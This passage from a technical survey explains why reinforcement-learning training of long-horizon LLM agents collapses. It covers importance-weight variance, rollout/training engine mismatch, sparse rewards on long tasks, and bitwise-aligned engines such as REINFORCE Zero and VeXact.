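The importance weight for a whole trajectory, $w = \prod_k \rho_k$, removes the bias completely. Its cost is variance. Li and Liu (2025), in an analytical sequel to a widely cited post on training collapse, compare the two problems through a standard result about gradient steps. Let $g$ be the true gradient, $\hat g$ the estimate, $\beta$ its bias and $\eta$ the learning rate. If the objective is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$, then

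$$\mathbb{E}[J(\theta + \eta \hat g)] - J(\theta) \;\ge\; \eta\left(\|g\|^2 + g \cdot \beta\right) - \frac{L \eta^2}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2.$$

A large enough bias against the true gradient makes the first term negative, and no learning rate can fix that. Variance increases the last term, so only a tiny learning rate guarantees progress, and training stalls.

The variance of $w$ depends on its mean square. At any point in the text, the average of $\rho_k$ over tokens from $\mu$ is 1, and the average of $\rho_k^2$ is $1 + \chi^2$, where $\chi^2$ is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Suppose it never exceeds $\chi^2_{\max}$. Averaging over the last token first contributes a factor of at most $1 + \chi^2_{\max}$. The second-last token contributes another, and so on back to the start. For $n$ tokens from the model,

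$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2] \le (1 + \chi^2_{\max})^n.$$

Li and Liu describe this exponential growth. It is an upper bound, but if every token's $\chi^2$ exceeds some fixed positive amount, the same steps also give an exponential lower bound.

Effective sample size estimates how many attempts are useful, given the spread of their weights. Swift's *training inference mismatch* documentation defines it as a share of the batch, $1/\mathbb{E}[(w/\mathbb{E}[w])^2]$, which equals 1 when all weights are equal. Suppose each weight $w$ is the product of $n$ token ratios $\rho_k$, which are independent and log-normal with mean 1. If their logarithms have a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.01$, a typical ratio is within about 1 percent of 1. Then $\mathbb{E}[\rho_k^2] = e^{\sigma^2}$, and the effective share is $e^{-n\sigma^2}$.

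| Tokens from the model | Effective share of the batch | Median weight of an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.007 |

At 100,000 tokens, a few attempts with large weights would supply almost all of the gradient. szrlee (2025), who added a range of importance weights to the verl library, advises keeping the effective share above 80 percent. In this example, the share falls below 80 percent at about 2,200 tokens.

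Capping the product limits the variance but affects long trajectories more than short ones. verl's documentation gives the example of an average token ratio of 1.1, which multiplies to 2.6 over 10 tokens and to about 13,780 over 100. A fixed limit would leave the short trajectory unchanged and either reduce the weight of the long one or discard it.

### Correcting one token at a time

*LLM-RL Training Stability* (Lu, 2025) describes the per-token ratios of PPO and GRPO as a first-order approximation to the full product. If each ratio is $1 + \delta_k$, the product is close to $1 + \sum_k \delta_k$ as long as the sum stays small. In the log-normal example, the sum typically has a magnitude of about 0.3 at 1,000 tokens and about 1 at 10,000 tokens, where the approximation is poor.

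The approximation ignores changes in which situations the agent reaches. Suppose the model has become less likely to run a certain search command on its first turn. Trajectories that begin with that command are now too common in the data. A per-token weight reduces the update for the command, but the next 40 turns still count in full. Training on those turns may teach the model how to act in situations it would now rarely reach.

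This omission produces a bias bound that grows with the square of length. For token $k$, the weight corrects the choice of that token, while $\mu$ still generated the $k-1$ tokens before it and the $n-k$ after it. Let $\Delta_{\max}$ be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' next-token distributions (the greatest difference in probability that they give to any set of tokens). Each of the $n-1$ uncorrected tokens can shift the distribution of trajectories by at most $\Delta_{\max}$. With rewards between 0 and 1, and no token's log-probability gradient larger than $G$, the error in one token's term is at most $2G(n-1)\Delta_{\max}$. Adding up $n$ terms gives

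$$\|\text{bias}\| \le 2G\, n(n-1)\, \Delta_{\max},$$

which has the order $n^2 \Delta_{\max}$ that Li and Liu report. The assumptions are severe, since $\Delta_{\max}$ must hold in every context that the policies could reach, however rare.

Li and Liu consider this bias tolerable when it comes only from updates to the weights, because clipping can keep those updates small. They expect it to cause problems when it comes from changes of expert or differences between engines, which clipping doesn't control.

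### How real errors depart from the example

The log-normal example assumes that errors are independent and similar in size. If they all had the same sign, the logarithm of the weight would grow in proportion to length rather than to its square root, and even 1,000 tokens would be too many. If positive and negative errors cancelled, the weight could stay near 1 indefinitely.

*CARM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real response of 8,619 tokens that falls between these cases. The logarithm of a token's ratio had an average absolute value of about 0.024, but positive and negative values mostly cancelled, leaving a net average only a tenth as large. Over 8,619 tokens, that still adds up to more than 21 nats, so the exact weight differed from 1 by a factor of more than a billion. No single token explains this, as the largest contributed just 0.43 percent of the total absolute error.

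Errors also vary with how predictable a token is. Yu and colleagues show that for two engines with the same weights,

$$\rho - 1 = (1 - p)(e^{\varepsilon} - 1),$$

where $p$ is the training engine's probability for the token and $\varepsilon$ is the difference in log-odds between the engines. They found that the spread of $\varepsilon$ hardly depends on $p$. Suppose an error doubles the odds. A token with a probability of 0.999 then gets a ratio of 1.001, while one with a probability of 0.1 gets 1.9. Much of an agent's output is predictable, such as the closing bracket of a command or a file name it has just read, and contributes almost nothing to the weight. That makes the example too pessimistic for many tokens.

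Errors on some tokens can be far larger than in the example. In Yu and colleagues' mixture-of-experts model after reinforcement learning, the mean squared ratio for a single token was above 22, compared with 1.0001 in the example. Nearly all of it came from rare, large disagreements. *LongCat-Next* (2026) traces many failures to a few tokens, or even one, with a probability above 0.4 in the rollout engine but as low as 0.01 in the training engine. The probabilities of the other tokens in the same sequence differed by about 0.001.

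The errors from policy lag also have heavy tails. In Li, Zhou and Lan's runs on the 1.7-billion-parameter model with stale data, the effective sample size of the per-token ratios fell below half at update 11, rather than at update 14 as predicted by a bell curve fitted to the average error. At update 11, the difference between training with capped per-token weights and on-policy training also began to exceed the difference between two on-policy runs.

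A longer response is more likely to contain a token whose probability differs greatly between the rollout and training engines, because it has more tokens. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems*, found that the largest difference in a response grew with its length. On hard mathematics problems with a 32-billion-parameter model, the largest difference reached 1.0, which means that one engine gave a token a probability near 1 while the other gave it a probability near 0. For a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic it was about 0.4, and they suggest that the mismatch may not matter on simple tasks.

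### A collapse in tool-use training

*When Speed Kills Stability*, a 2025 post by Liu, Li and colleagues at ByteDance, drew wide attention to these problems. They used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base, to solve problems over several turns with a tool. Each training step used 64 prompts and sampled 16 trajectories for each, or 1,024 in total. Some runs made a single update from all of them and so were nominally on-policy, while others split them into four updates. Four runs failed in the same way: after a period of steady learning, the gradient exploded and the model collapsed. The usual remedies didn't help. Because even the nominally on-policy runs failed, Liu and colleagues began to suspect the engines.

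Wang lists the warning signs they saw. Reward fluctuated abnormally, as did entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. The gradient and the training engine's perplexity then exploded together. (Perplexity is high when an engine finds a text improbable, so the training engine was assigning very low probabilities to text that the rollout engine had just generated.)

The divergence between the engines also depended on the hardware. According to Lu's summary, it was 0.0005 to 0.001 on Nvidia's H20 processors, 0.001 to 0.01 on the L20s that Liu and colleagues used, and 0.01 to 1 on A100s. A run that collapsed on L20s could become stable when resumed from a checkpoint on H20s. Lu also explains that tools might increase the divergence because their output is often unlike anything in the training data. The model then tends to assign lower probabilities to the tokens it generates,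 and the engines' probabilities differ most for improbable tokens.

The change of processor is the best evidence here because it changes the arithmetic but not the algorithm. The warning signs are weaker evidence because a model failing for another reason would also produce more improbable tokens, which would widen the gap. Liu and colleagues have since corrected several derivations and interpretations of their figures, and narrowed their claims to the runs that support them. However, later experiments that removed the mismatch suggest that it can cause a collapse by itself.

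Average divergence can also look normal while training is failing. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* compares a healthy run with one whose reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over some 650 updates while its estimated KL stayed close to the healthy run's. The training engine had recomputed the old probabilities, so the estimate compared that engine with itself.

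### How much a loose bound proves

The per-token objective predicts how much an update will change the expected reward, and the classical bound limits the error in that prediction. This bound grows with the square of the trajectory's length. If $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the largest total variation distance at any token, position $k$ adds at most $4(k-1)\varepsilon_{\max}^2$. One factor of $\varepsilon_{\max}$ comes from the choice of that token and the other from the shift in the contexts before it. Over $n$ tokens, the sum is $2n(n-1)\varepsilon_{\max}^2$, which is at most $n(n-1)\delta$ if $\delta$ is the largest KL divergence at any token. For 4,096 tokens and a $\delta$ of 0.0001, Li and colleagues give a limit of 1,677, on a task where the reward is at most 1. Tighter bounds reduce the limit to about 4 under further assumptions. That is still too high to guarantee anything, though a high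 limit doesn't mean that training will fail.

With a limit of 1,677, the theory no longer guarantees improvement, but this doesn't show that training will fail. The actual value would come near the limit only if every token had the largest error allowed and all the errors distorted the objective in the same direction. One rare context can also set $\delta$ for the whole calculation.

The direction of the errors seems to matter more than their total size. With 8-bit generation, Li, Zhou and Lan measured a total error of 8.9 nats on long responses, enough to put the exact weight off by a factor of about 7,000. After a per-token correction, the remaining bias in the gradient was no larger than its ordinary noise. With stale model weights and the same correction, training began to go wrong around update 12, when the total error had reached the same size. They argue that the learner's own updates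 create the lag, so its errors line up with the gradient. The resulting bias enters the next update and increases the lag, whereas the error from 8-bit generation stays roughly constant.

Li and Liu reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that lag is tolerable and engine mismatch is dangerous. The two conclusions come from different cases. Li and Liu assume that clipping keeps the lag small and worry about mixture-of-experts models, where a change of expert can alter a probability by a factor of hundreds. Li, Zhou and Lan trained small dense models for 40 updates and let the lag grow. Most of the largest agents are mixture-of-experts models trained asynchronously, so they face both problems.

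## Why long tasks yield few informative samples

Policy-gradient methods learn by comparing outcomes, so they need attempts that end differently. The third complaint is that long tasks produce too few such attempts, which would be a problem even if the two engines agreed exactly and every attempt arrived on time. Most attempts fail, each one takes a lot of compute, and a single reward at the end gives little indication of which of several hundred steps to change.

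### How failures compound

Suppose an agent gets each step (one turn) right with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps, and one mistake ruins the task. The agent completes a task of $H$ steps with probability $0.99^H$, which is 37 percent for 100 steps and 0.7 percent for 500.

A GRPO group teaches the model nothing when all its attempts get the same reward. If attempts succeed independently with probability $p$, a group of $n$ has mixed outcomes with probability

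$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n,$$

which Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, call the task's signal coverage. For groups of eight, the example gives:

| Steps in the task | Success rate | All eight fail | All eight succeed | Steps generated per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | about 0% | 45% | 11 |
| 100 | 37% | 3% | about 0% | 273 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 95% | about 0% | 76,000 |

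The last column assumes that failed attempts run to full length. Under that assumption, a 500-step task takes about 280 times as much work per success as a 100-step task. To have an 80 percent chance of at least one success, a group needs four attempts on the 100-step task and about 245 on the 500-step task. Very short tasks also produce many uninformative groups, since nearly half of their groups contain only successes.

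The few groups that carry a signal on a hard task are noisy. Pu and colleagues point out that a lone success among $n$ attempts gets an advantage of $\sqrt{n-1}$. In a group of eight, the success gets 2.6 and each failure gets −0.38, so that one attempt has as much weight as the seven failures combined, even if it succeeded by luck.

Methods without groups also run short of informative samples. Suppose one parameter sets the log-odds of getting each step right, which happens with probability $q$, and training uses plain REINFORCE without a baseline. A failure contributes nothing and a success always contributes $H(1-q)$, so the average gradient is $H(1-q)q^H$. At $q = 0.99$ that is 0.09 for 10 steps, 0.37 for 100 and 0.03 for 500. The batch needs $(1-q^H)/q^H$ attempts to keep the noise in its average no larger than the gradient. That is about two attempts at 100 steps and 151 at 500, and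 the number grows exponentially with length. *h1* (2025) proves a similar result for a simplified model of multi-step reasoning, in which training on short tasks first avoids the exponential growth.

The example is pessimistic because real agents can often repair their mistakes. If this one noticed and fixed nine mistakes in ten, the chance of an uncorrected mistake would fall to 0.001 per step, and the 500-step task would succeed 61 percent of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which measures how many steps language models can execute correctly, recommends self-correction for tasks where mistakes are easy to undo. However, an average success rate can overstate how many groups provide a signal. A model that always solves half its tasks and never solves the other half succeeds 50 percent of the time, but none of its groups provides a signal.

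### What one attempt costs and teaches

Long attempts take longer to generate and to learn from. In *Agentic ESOpt*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on Sudoku puzzles that needed at least 5, 10 or 15 moves, with one cell filled per move. Training took 5.4, 13.1 and 19.0 hours respectively on the same four processors. Strictly on-policy training uses each attempt for only one update.

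The reward also has to cover more decisions. In the example above, a failed 500-step attempt contains about five wrong steps and 495 right ones, and GRPO makes all of them less probable. The update is still correct on average, because right steps appear more often in successes, but a batch with hardly any successes has little to offset the penalty on right steps. Zheng and colleagues argue that the variance of the gradient grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns. The update sums one log-probability gradient per turn, and the variances of these terms add if the terms are nearly uncorrelated and no single action has much influence on the reward. These conditions are more likely to hold in a long task where the agent can recover from mistakes than in one where a single command decides the outcome.

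Many of the extra steps may not be worth learning from. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes training an agent for research tasks that take up to 75 turns. When the agent was allowed all 75 turns from the start, its early attempts often ended in long runs of poor actions after it had lost the right line of inquiry. *Long-MDR* therefore started with a lower turn limit and raised it as the policy improved.

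### Varying the length alone

Long tasks are usually harder in other ways too, so it is difficult to tell whether length itself is to blame. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of length by building tasks with the same decision rules and the same kind of reasoning that differed only in how many actions the agent needed. In Sudoku, for instance, the number of empty cells sets the number of moves. They also used web navigation and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. According to labindex's *horizon length*, a short note on the study, they mostly trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and ran further tests on a 4-billion-parameter model.

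Greater length alone made training severely unstable. According to WisPaper's summary of the results, *The Hidden Wall* (2026), training collapsed at the third and fourth of the study's length levels (about 20 to 30 empty cells) but not at the first two. Kim and colleagues attribute the failures to the two problems above: successes become hard to find, and the final reward doesn't identify which steps mattered.

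They then shortened the tasks in two ways. Macro actions let the agent do several things in one turn, such as filling three cells at once. Subgoals divide the task into parts that a program can check separately, such as one 3×3 block of the Sudoku grid. Both made training more stable and raised final performance. WisPaper reports that macro actions worked better when the model chose how many moves to bundle than when the number was fixed. According to labindex, artificially lengthening the horizon again eventually brought back the training collapse, which is good evidence that length is a cause.

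Subgoals help because each part of a task succeeds more often than the whole and can earn its own reward. If a 100-step task is split into five parts of 20 steps, each part succeeds 82 percent of the time. Macro actions bundle moves into fewer turns, but the agent still has to fill every cell correctly, so bundling would not change the success rate if every error came from choosing the wrong digit. Some errors probably arise once per turn instead, such as when the model misreads the updated board or formats a move badly, and taking fewer turns reduces these errors.

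The Sudoku experiment by Zheng and colleagues gives actual success rates, on 32 test puzzles for each length:

| Success rate | 5 moves | 10 moves | 15 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64% | 31% | 10% |
| PPO | 91% | 56% | 0% |
| GRPO, better of two configurations | 85% | 68% | 41% |

On the longest puzzles, the model did worse after PPO training than before it. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to PPO's critic, which failed to learn useful predictions from a reward that came only at the end. Models trained with GRPO also did worse as puzzles got longer, but they beat the untrained model by 30 points at 15 moves and by only 22 at 5, so the extra length did little to stop GRPO from learning.

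Compounding alone doesn't explain the decline either. If the untrained model's 64 percent came from five equally reliable moves, fifteen such moves would succeed 26 percent of the time, well above the actual 10 percent. A board with more blanks offers fewer clues, so each move may be harder. Sudoku is therefore a less pure test of length than it seems, and the same doubt applies to some extent to Kim and colleagues' experiments. Zheng and colleagues propose evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move toward those that raise the reward. This method solved 53 percent of the longest puzzles and beat GRPO, but its lead was four puzzles out of 32.

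Kim and colleagues also found that models trained on shortened tasks could often handle longer ones. According to WisPaper, a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve some with 45, though it struggled when a puzzle required a solving technique it had not learned. If this held widely, developers could avoid much of the scarcity by training on short tasks. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports a case where it did not hold. After supervised training on 4-step workflows, a 1.7-billion-parameter model completed them perfectly, but it completed only 25 percent of 8-step workflows and none with 16 steps. Its skill at a single step did not carry over to longer histories either. Even when the test supplied all the earlier steps correctly, the model chose the right next action only about half the time in the 16-step workflows.

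Gradually raising the limit on interactions is a compromise between a low limit and a high one. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites AgentGym-RL, an earlier project in which a large fixed limit made training unstable and a slowly rising limit helped. Elastic Horizon adjusts the limit based on the attempts it observes rather than on a set schedule. But a low limit helps only if the agent can solve some tasks within it. If a task needs 60 turns, every attempt will fail under a limit of 20.

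### Collapse in RAGEN

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave an early description of how multi-turn training collapses. The researchers trained 0.5-billion-parameter models on three small games and a 3-billion-parameter model on WebShop, a simulated online store. The games were Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle; Frozen Lake, where the agent sometimes slips in the wrong direction; and a choice between two gambles. Each batch had 16 attempts at each of 8 starting positions, with at most five turns per attempt.

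In the gambling game and Sokoban, PPO and GRPO both improved at first and then collapsed, PPO later than GRPO. The model reasoned about its choices in varied ways in early attempts but later repeated the same phrases whatever the situation, which Wang and colleagues named the Echo Trap. In Sokoban, where the model earned the same reward for sound reasoning as for lucky trial and error, its reasoning shrank from about 307 tokens to 90 over 200 updates.

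The spread of rewards often changed before the average did. With PPO on Frozen Lake, the spread dropped sharply around update 40, while performance was still near its best, and the average reward collapsed around update 90. Gradient spikes came last, and training usually did not recover after them. Wang and colleagues responded by training only on the starting positions where rewards varied most. Keeping the top three quarters delayed the Frozen Lake collapse from update 100 to 140, and keeping the top half prevented it for the whole run.

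GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which may make a loss of variety more dangerous. If 15 of 16 attempts get the same reward and the other gets 0.1 less for bad formatting, the penalty used in RAGEN, that attempt's advantage is −3.87, the same as if it had failed the whole task. Once the model solves nearly every task, such trivial differences can supply most of the gradient.

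RAGEN is weak evidence about length, though people often cite it for this. Its attempts had at most five turns, and the gambling game, where training also collapsed, had only one. *From Reasoning to Agentic* treats the Echo Trap as a failure observed in one study, not as a general law about horizons. The more useful lesson is that training can fail once outcomes stop varying, and long tasks are one possible cause of that.

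### Few tasks, many attempts

The best-known counterexample to the claim that long tasks yield few informative samples is LOOP, a method that Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple introduced in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025). They used it to train a 32-billion-parameter model in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps with 457 functions, where an agent writes code to do tasks such as paying back a friend. The agent had up to 40 turns per task. LOOP is PPO without a critic. Its baseline for each attempt is the average reward of the other attempts at the same task, and it makes several updates from each batch.

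The training set had only 72 tasks, made up of three variants of each of 24 scenarios. Success on unseen tasks still rose from 39 percent to 71 percent in the best run, and to an average of 66 percent over three runs. OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 62 percent.

Training used only 72 tasks, but the model attempted each one many times. Each round collected up to 240 attempts, and the best run lasted about 90 rounds, so the model learned from some 20,000 attempts, or nearly 300 per task. The attempts also varied. After training, 98 of 100 attempts at one task succeeded, and 94 of those used different sequences of function calls. Chen and colleagues think this variety explains why the model didn't memorize 72 solutions. By contrast, supervised training on one reference solution per task reduced success to 6 percent, although some of those solutions relied on facts that an agent could find only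 by exploring.

Successes were also plentiful, as the untrained model solved 87 of the 90 available training tasks at least once with repeated sampling. The reward was the fraction of tests passed, so even when every attempt in a group failed, their rewards could differ in useful ways. Chen and colleagues also left out the hardest tasks, because including them had not helped and sometimes hurt. LOOP therefore shows that a policy gradient can learn a great deal from a few tasks that the model can already sometimes solve, but not what happens when successes are rare. At the 0.7 percent success rate of the 500-step example, 300 attempts at a task would contain about two successes.

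Reusing each batch for several updates could get more training out of a small number of attempts, but the evidence is mixed. Averaged over three runs, LOOP, which reuses batches, scored 66 percent and a similar on-policy method scored 56 percent, although their formulas also weight long attempts differently. When both methods divided advantages by the standard deviation, each scored 60 percent. In RAGEN, agents learned faster when every update used fresh attempts than when a batch was reused five or ten times.

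Pu and colleagues took the opposite approach on the same benchmark and generated far more attempts. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 90 tasks, with 32 attempts at each task per update, or about 259,000 attempts over 90 updates. The reward was 1 only if every test passed. Groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about 10 updates, and the model reached 79.5 percent on unseen tasks. By the end, more than 99 percent of training attempts succeeded, and most groups no longer provided a training signal because every attempt in them succeeded.

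In retraining runs that each changed one setting, using groups of 8 attempts instead of 32 lowered the score by 16.4 points, and making two updates from each batch lowered it by 17.4. Rewarding partial success lowered it by only 1.8 points. The smaller groups also cut the total number of attempts to a quarter, so this test can't separate the effect of group size from that of the amount of data. RAGEN kept the total fixed and found that group size had almost no effect on the training game, while groups of four did best on two other games.

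Leaving out the hardest tasks lowered performance by 6.0 points, which contradicts the finding from LOOP. Pu and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage. A task with a 5 percent success rate produces both successes and failures in 26 percent of groups of six, the size used for LOOP, and in 81 percent of groups of 32. Coverage does not fully explain the difference, because LOOP's partial credit gave many of the remaining groups of six a training signal too. Perhaps on hard tasks that signal mostly rewarded progress in the wrong direction.

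Large groups are practical in AppWorld because attempts take fairly little compute. When Pu and colleagues applied the same approach to repairing real software, they cut the group size to 16 because each attempt took much more. The success rate still rose to 47.9 percent, but the untrained model had already succeeded in 31.3 percent of attempts. If it had started at 0.7 percent, about 90 percent of groups of 16 would have contained only failures.

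## Whether making the two engines agree is enough

Of the three problems, only the mismatch between the rollout engine and the training engine is one that engineers can hope to remove completely. The argument for concentrating on it is that the REINFORCE derivation is correct for trajectories sampled from the policy being updated, but developers have been using trajectories from a slightly different policy. If that causes the brittleness, they should make the two engines' arithmetic agree without changing the algorithm.

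Requiring both engines to produce exactly the same numbers would also make bugs easier to find, because any difference would be a bug. When the engines differ slightly on every token, a developer can't easily tell harmless rounding from a real fault. In *IsoExec*, which describes an aligned system built on the open-source training library SkyRL, Jiang (2026) complains that this makes new algorithms, new environments and faster code hard to debug.

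### How two engines reach the same bits

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a processor. Fast kernels often split a long sum differently depending on how many requests they are handling, so a token's probability can depend on unrelated requests in the same batch. A batch-invariant kernel always splits the sum in the same way. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes an early demonstration in which vLLM and a training engine called TorchTitan produced identical numbers during the training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

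Larger models spread each sum over several GPUs, and the two engines usually use different numbers of GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* removes the resulting mismatch by fixing the order of the additions within and between GPUs. For a sum with eight parts, both engines add the parts in pairs, then add the pairs, then add the two halves. Two GPUs can each compute one half, or four GPUs can each compute one pair, and the result is the same to the last bit. IsoExec extends this to mixture-of-experts models by adding the experts' outputs in a fixed order, whichever GPUs hold the experts.

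Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*, achieved the same agreement on 64 of Google's TPU processors. They compared three calculations of each sampled token's probability: the one made while generating it, the rollout engine's later calculation over the whole text, and the training engine's. If the first two differ, the fault lies inside the rollout engine, and if the last two differ, it lies between the engines. Only the probability calculation has to match, so the engines can stay separate. The training engine runs the rollout engine's kernels for that calculation and uses separate code to compute the gradient.

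Some models need more than a fixed order of addition. Qwen3.5, for example, has layers that compress earlier text into a running summary. Training engines compute this summary for many tokens in parallel, while rollout engines update it one token at a time. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but Jiang found that individual outputs could differ by up to 0.25. TorchTitan's developers had removed the difference by using the token-by-token method in training too. Jiang says they reported that this made mathematics training two to three times slower and a terminal-agent workload about five times slower. IsoExec instead computes the summary at regular intervals and then fills in the gaps in parallel, which makes the training pass through such a layer 1.43 times slower.

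The overhead of making the engines agree varies a lot between systems. On eight GPUs with a 35-billion-parameter model, IsoExec increased generation time by 31 percent, training computation time by 19 percent and the time for a complete training step by 25 percent. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a more heavily optimized implementation in vLLM reduced generation throughput by only 8.7 percent. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, call complete agreement impractical because it slows generation so much. The DeepSeek-V4-Flash result suggests that this is no longer true of every model. However, the overhead also depends on the alternative. A developer who would otherwise generate text with 8-bit numbers and train with 16-bit ones has to give up the savings from 8-bit generation or make the training engine reproduce the 8-bit arithmetic.

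### REINFORCE Zero

With aligned engines, synchronous training is truly on-policy as long as each batch gets a single update. Asynchronous training still has policy lag, so alignment is less obviously helpful there. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* that it does help. They present REINFORCE Zero, a method from NVIDIA Research and the company Inferact that combines aligned kernels with asynchronous training.

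The argument depends on separating the two sources of off-policy error. Policy lag changes the probabilities smoothly, and importance weights can correct for it. Differences between kernels fluctuate, and they still cause trouble even with importance weights. The weight is calculated the same way in both cases, as one probability divided by another, but the sizes are very different. If an update lowers a token's probability from 0.30 to 0.28, the token's weight is 0.93. If the rollout engine gives a token a probability of 0.01 and a change of expert raises it to 0.4 in the training engine, the weight is 40, and that token can dominate the update. Capping such a weight or discarding the sample would add bias.

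REINFORCE Zero removes the kernel differences, then corrects the remaining mismatch by giving each token its own importance weight, computed from the probability that the rollout engine recorded. It uses no clipping and no rule for rejecting samples.

Training remained stable for 20,000 updates, whereas many of the collapses described so far came within a few hundred. The mathematics experiments used policy lags of two and eight updates. On agentic tool use, the model still learned at a lag of 64. If the policy updated every 10 minutes, a lag of 64 would allow attempts to last more than ten hours.

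REINFORCE Zero also had 2.40 times the training-step throughput of synchronous training. Both systems used aligned kernels, so the figure measures the benefit of asynchronous training but not the slowdown from alignment. If alignment lengthened a synchronous step by 25 percent, as in IsoExec, REINFORCE Zero would still have about 1.9 times the throughput of an unaligned synchronous system. An unaligned asynchronous system would be faster only if it didn't collapse.

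The lag of 64 is harder to interpret because it counts updates, and how far the policy moves in 64 updates depends on the learning rate and batch size. Li, Zhou and Lan's training began to go wrong at around update 12, with capped importance weights and a rollout engine whose parameters were never updated. Sixty-four small updates might change a policy less than 12 large ones. We also can't tell from the age of the data how many turns the tasks took. The result shows that a policy gradient can learn to use tools from very old data, which many critics would not have predicted, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a long horizon.

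### When rounding triggers the clip

Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues (2026), in *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL*, describe one way small numerical differences can stop a model from learning. They were testing a new asynchronous version of GRPO in TRL, Hugging Face's training library, on a very easy task. The reward was minus the number of tokens in the response, so the best policy was to stop immediately. A 0.6-billion-parameter model should have learned this within a handful of updates, but with the default settings it didn't learn it at all.

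The trouble came from PPO's clip, which GRPO also uses. Suppose the rollout engine gives a token a probability of 0.100, and the training engine gives it 0.125 with the same weights. The ratio is 1.25, above the clip's limit of 1.2. If the token has a positive advantage, the clip sets its gradient to zero, as if training had already raised its probability enough, although the policy hasn't changed. Dirhoussi and colleagues call this phantom clipping. The typical gap they measured was about 0.076 nats, or 8 percent, which is within the limit, but rare tokens had far larger gaps.

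They varied the number formats and the learning rate:

| Stored weights | Arithmetic in training | Arithmetic in generation | Learning rate | Learned the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | BF16 | BF16 | 0.000001 | Yes |
| 32-bit | 32-bit | BF16 | 0.000001 | No |
| 32-bit | 32-bit | 32-bit | 0.000001 | Yes |
| 32-bit | 32-bit | BF16 | 0.00001 | Yes |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 0.000001 | No |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 0.00001 | Yes |
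| FP16 | FP16 | FP16 | 0.000001 | Yes |

In the first two rows, reducing the precision of the training arithmetic to match generation turned a failure into a success. Ordinary synchronous GRPO showed the same pattern, so the asynchronous code did not cause the failure.

In the fifth row, training failed even though both engines used BF16, so matching formats is not enough. The likely reason is that most of the weights couldn't change, because BF16 drops any addition smaller than about 1/256 of the number it is added to. For example, an update of 0.000001 has no effect on a stored weight larger than about 0.00026.

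A toy task with a 0.6-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about large agents, but Jiang cites a similar case at a much larger scale. The company Fireworks trained GLM-5.2 with an average KL divergence of about 0.013 between the engines. Clipping discarded roughly 45 percent of the tokens, and the reward collapsed at around step 20. In a run where the engines agreed bit for bit, clipping discarded no tokens and training remained stable. REINFORCE Zero can't fail in this way because it doesn't clip.

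### Testing the cause directly

A growing mismatch can be a symptom of a failing run as well as its cause. To find out which, researchers at ByteDance removed the mismatch in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (May 2026). They built VeXact, a rollout engine whose probabilities match those of the FSDP training engine bit for bit, and compared it with vLLM in otherwise identical runs.

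The first comparison used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so neither policy lag nor clipping could affect the result. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved until about update 280 and then got worse. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its reward on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same model continued to improve, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 reward of 0.534. A dense model with 1.7 billion parameters was also much more stable with VeXact.

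The second comparison used GRPO on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with several updates per batch. With VeXact, the training reward stayed at around 0.93. With vLLM, the researchers tried both common sources for the old probabilities in PPO's ratio. When the training engine recomputed them, the reward declined, partly recovered, then fell almost to zero after about 1,665 steps. When the training code used the probabilities that vLLM had recorded, the reward dropped to about 0.4 and never recovered. VeXact also did better than vLLM on a second mathematics dataset, on a small Llama model and with two other random seeds.

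The failure with recorded probabilities is more informative than the other one because its ratio has the correct denominator. The researchers attribute it to the gradient, which still comes from the training engine's version of the policy. An update can depend on quirks of that engine's arithmetic, and the improvement then doesn't carry over when the rollout engine loads the new weights. To check this, they recomputed the probabilities of past tokens after each of the first 10 updates on school arithmetic problems. For 17.3 percent of the tokens, the probability had moved the wrong way, down after a positive advantage or up after a negative one. With VeXact, none had. This is a second reason why importance weights might handle policy lag better than a mismatch between engines. The weights correct for which tokens the old policy sampled, but they can't make an improvement in one engine appear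 in the other.

These experiments are good evidence that a mismatch can cause a collapse by itself, but they don't show that bitwise agreement is the only cure. A combination of the truncated weights that Yao and colleagues proposed and a rule for rejecting whole responses came close to VeXact's results. The researchers point out that without an exact engine for comparison, developers would largely have to guess the thresholds for such rules.

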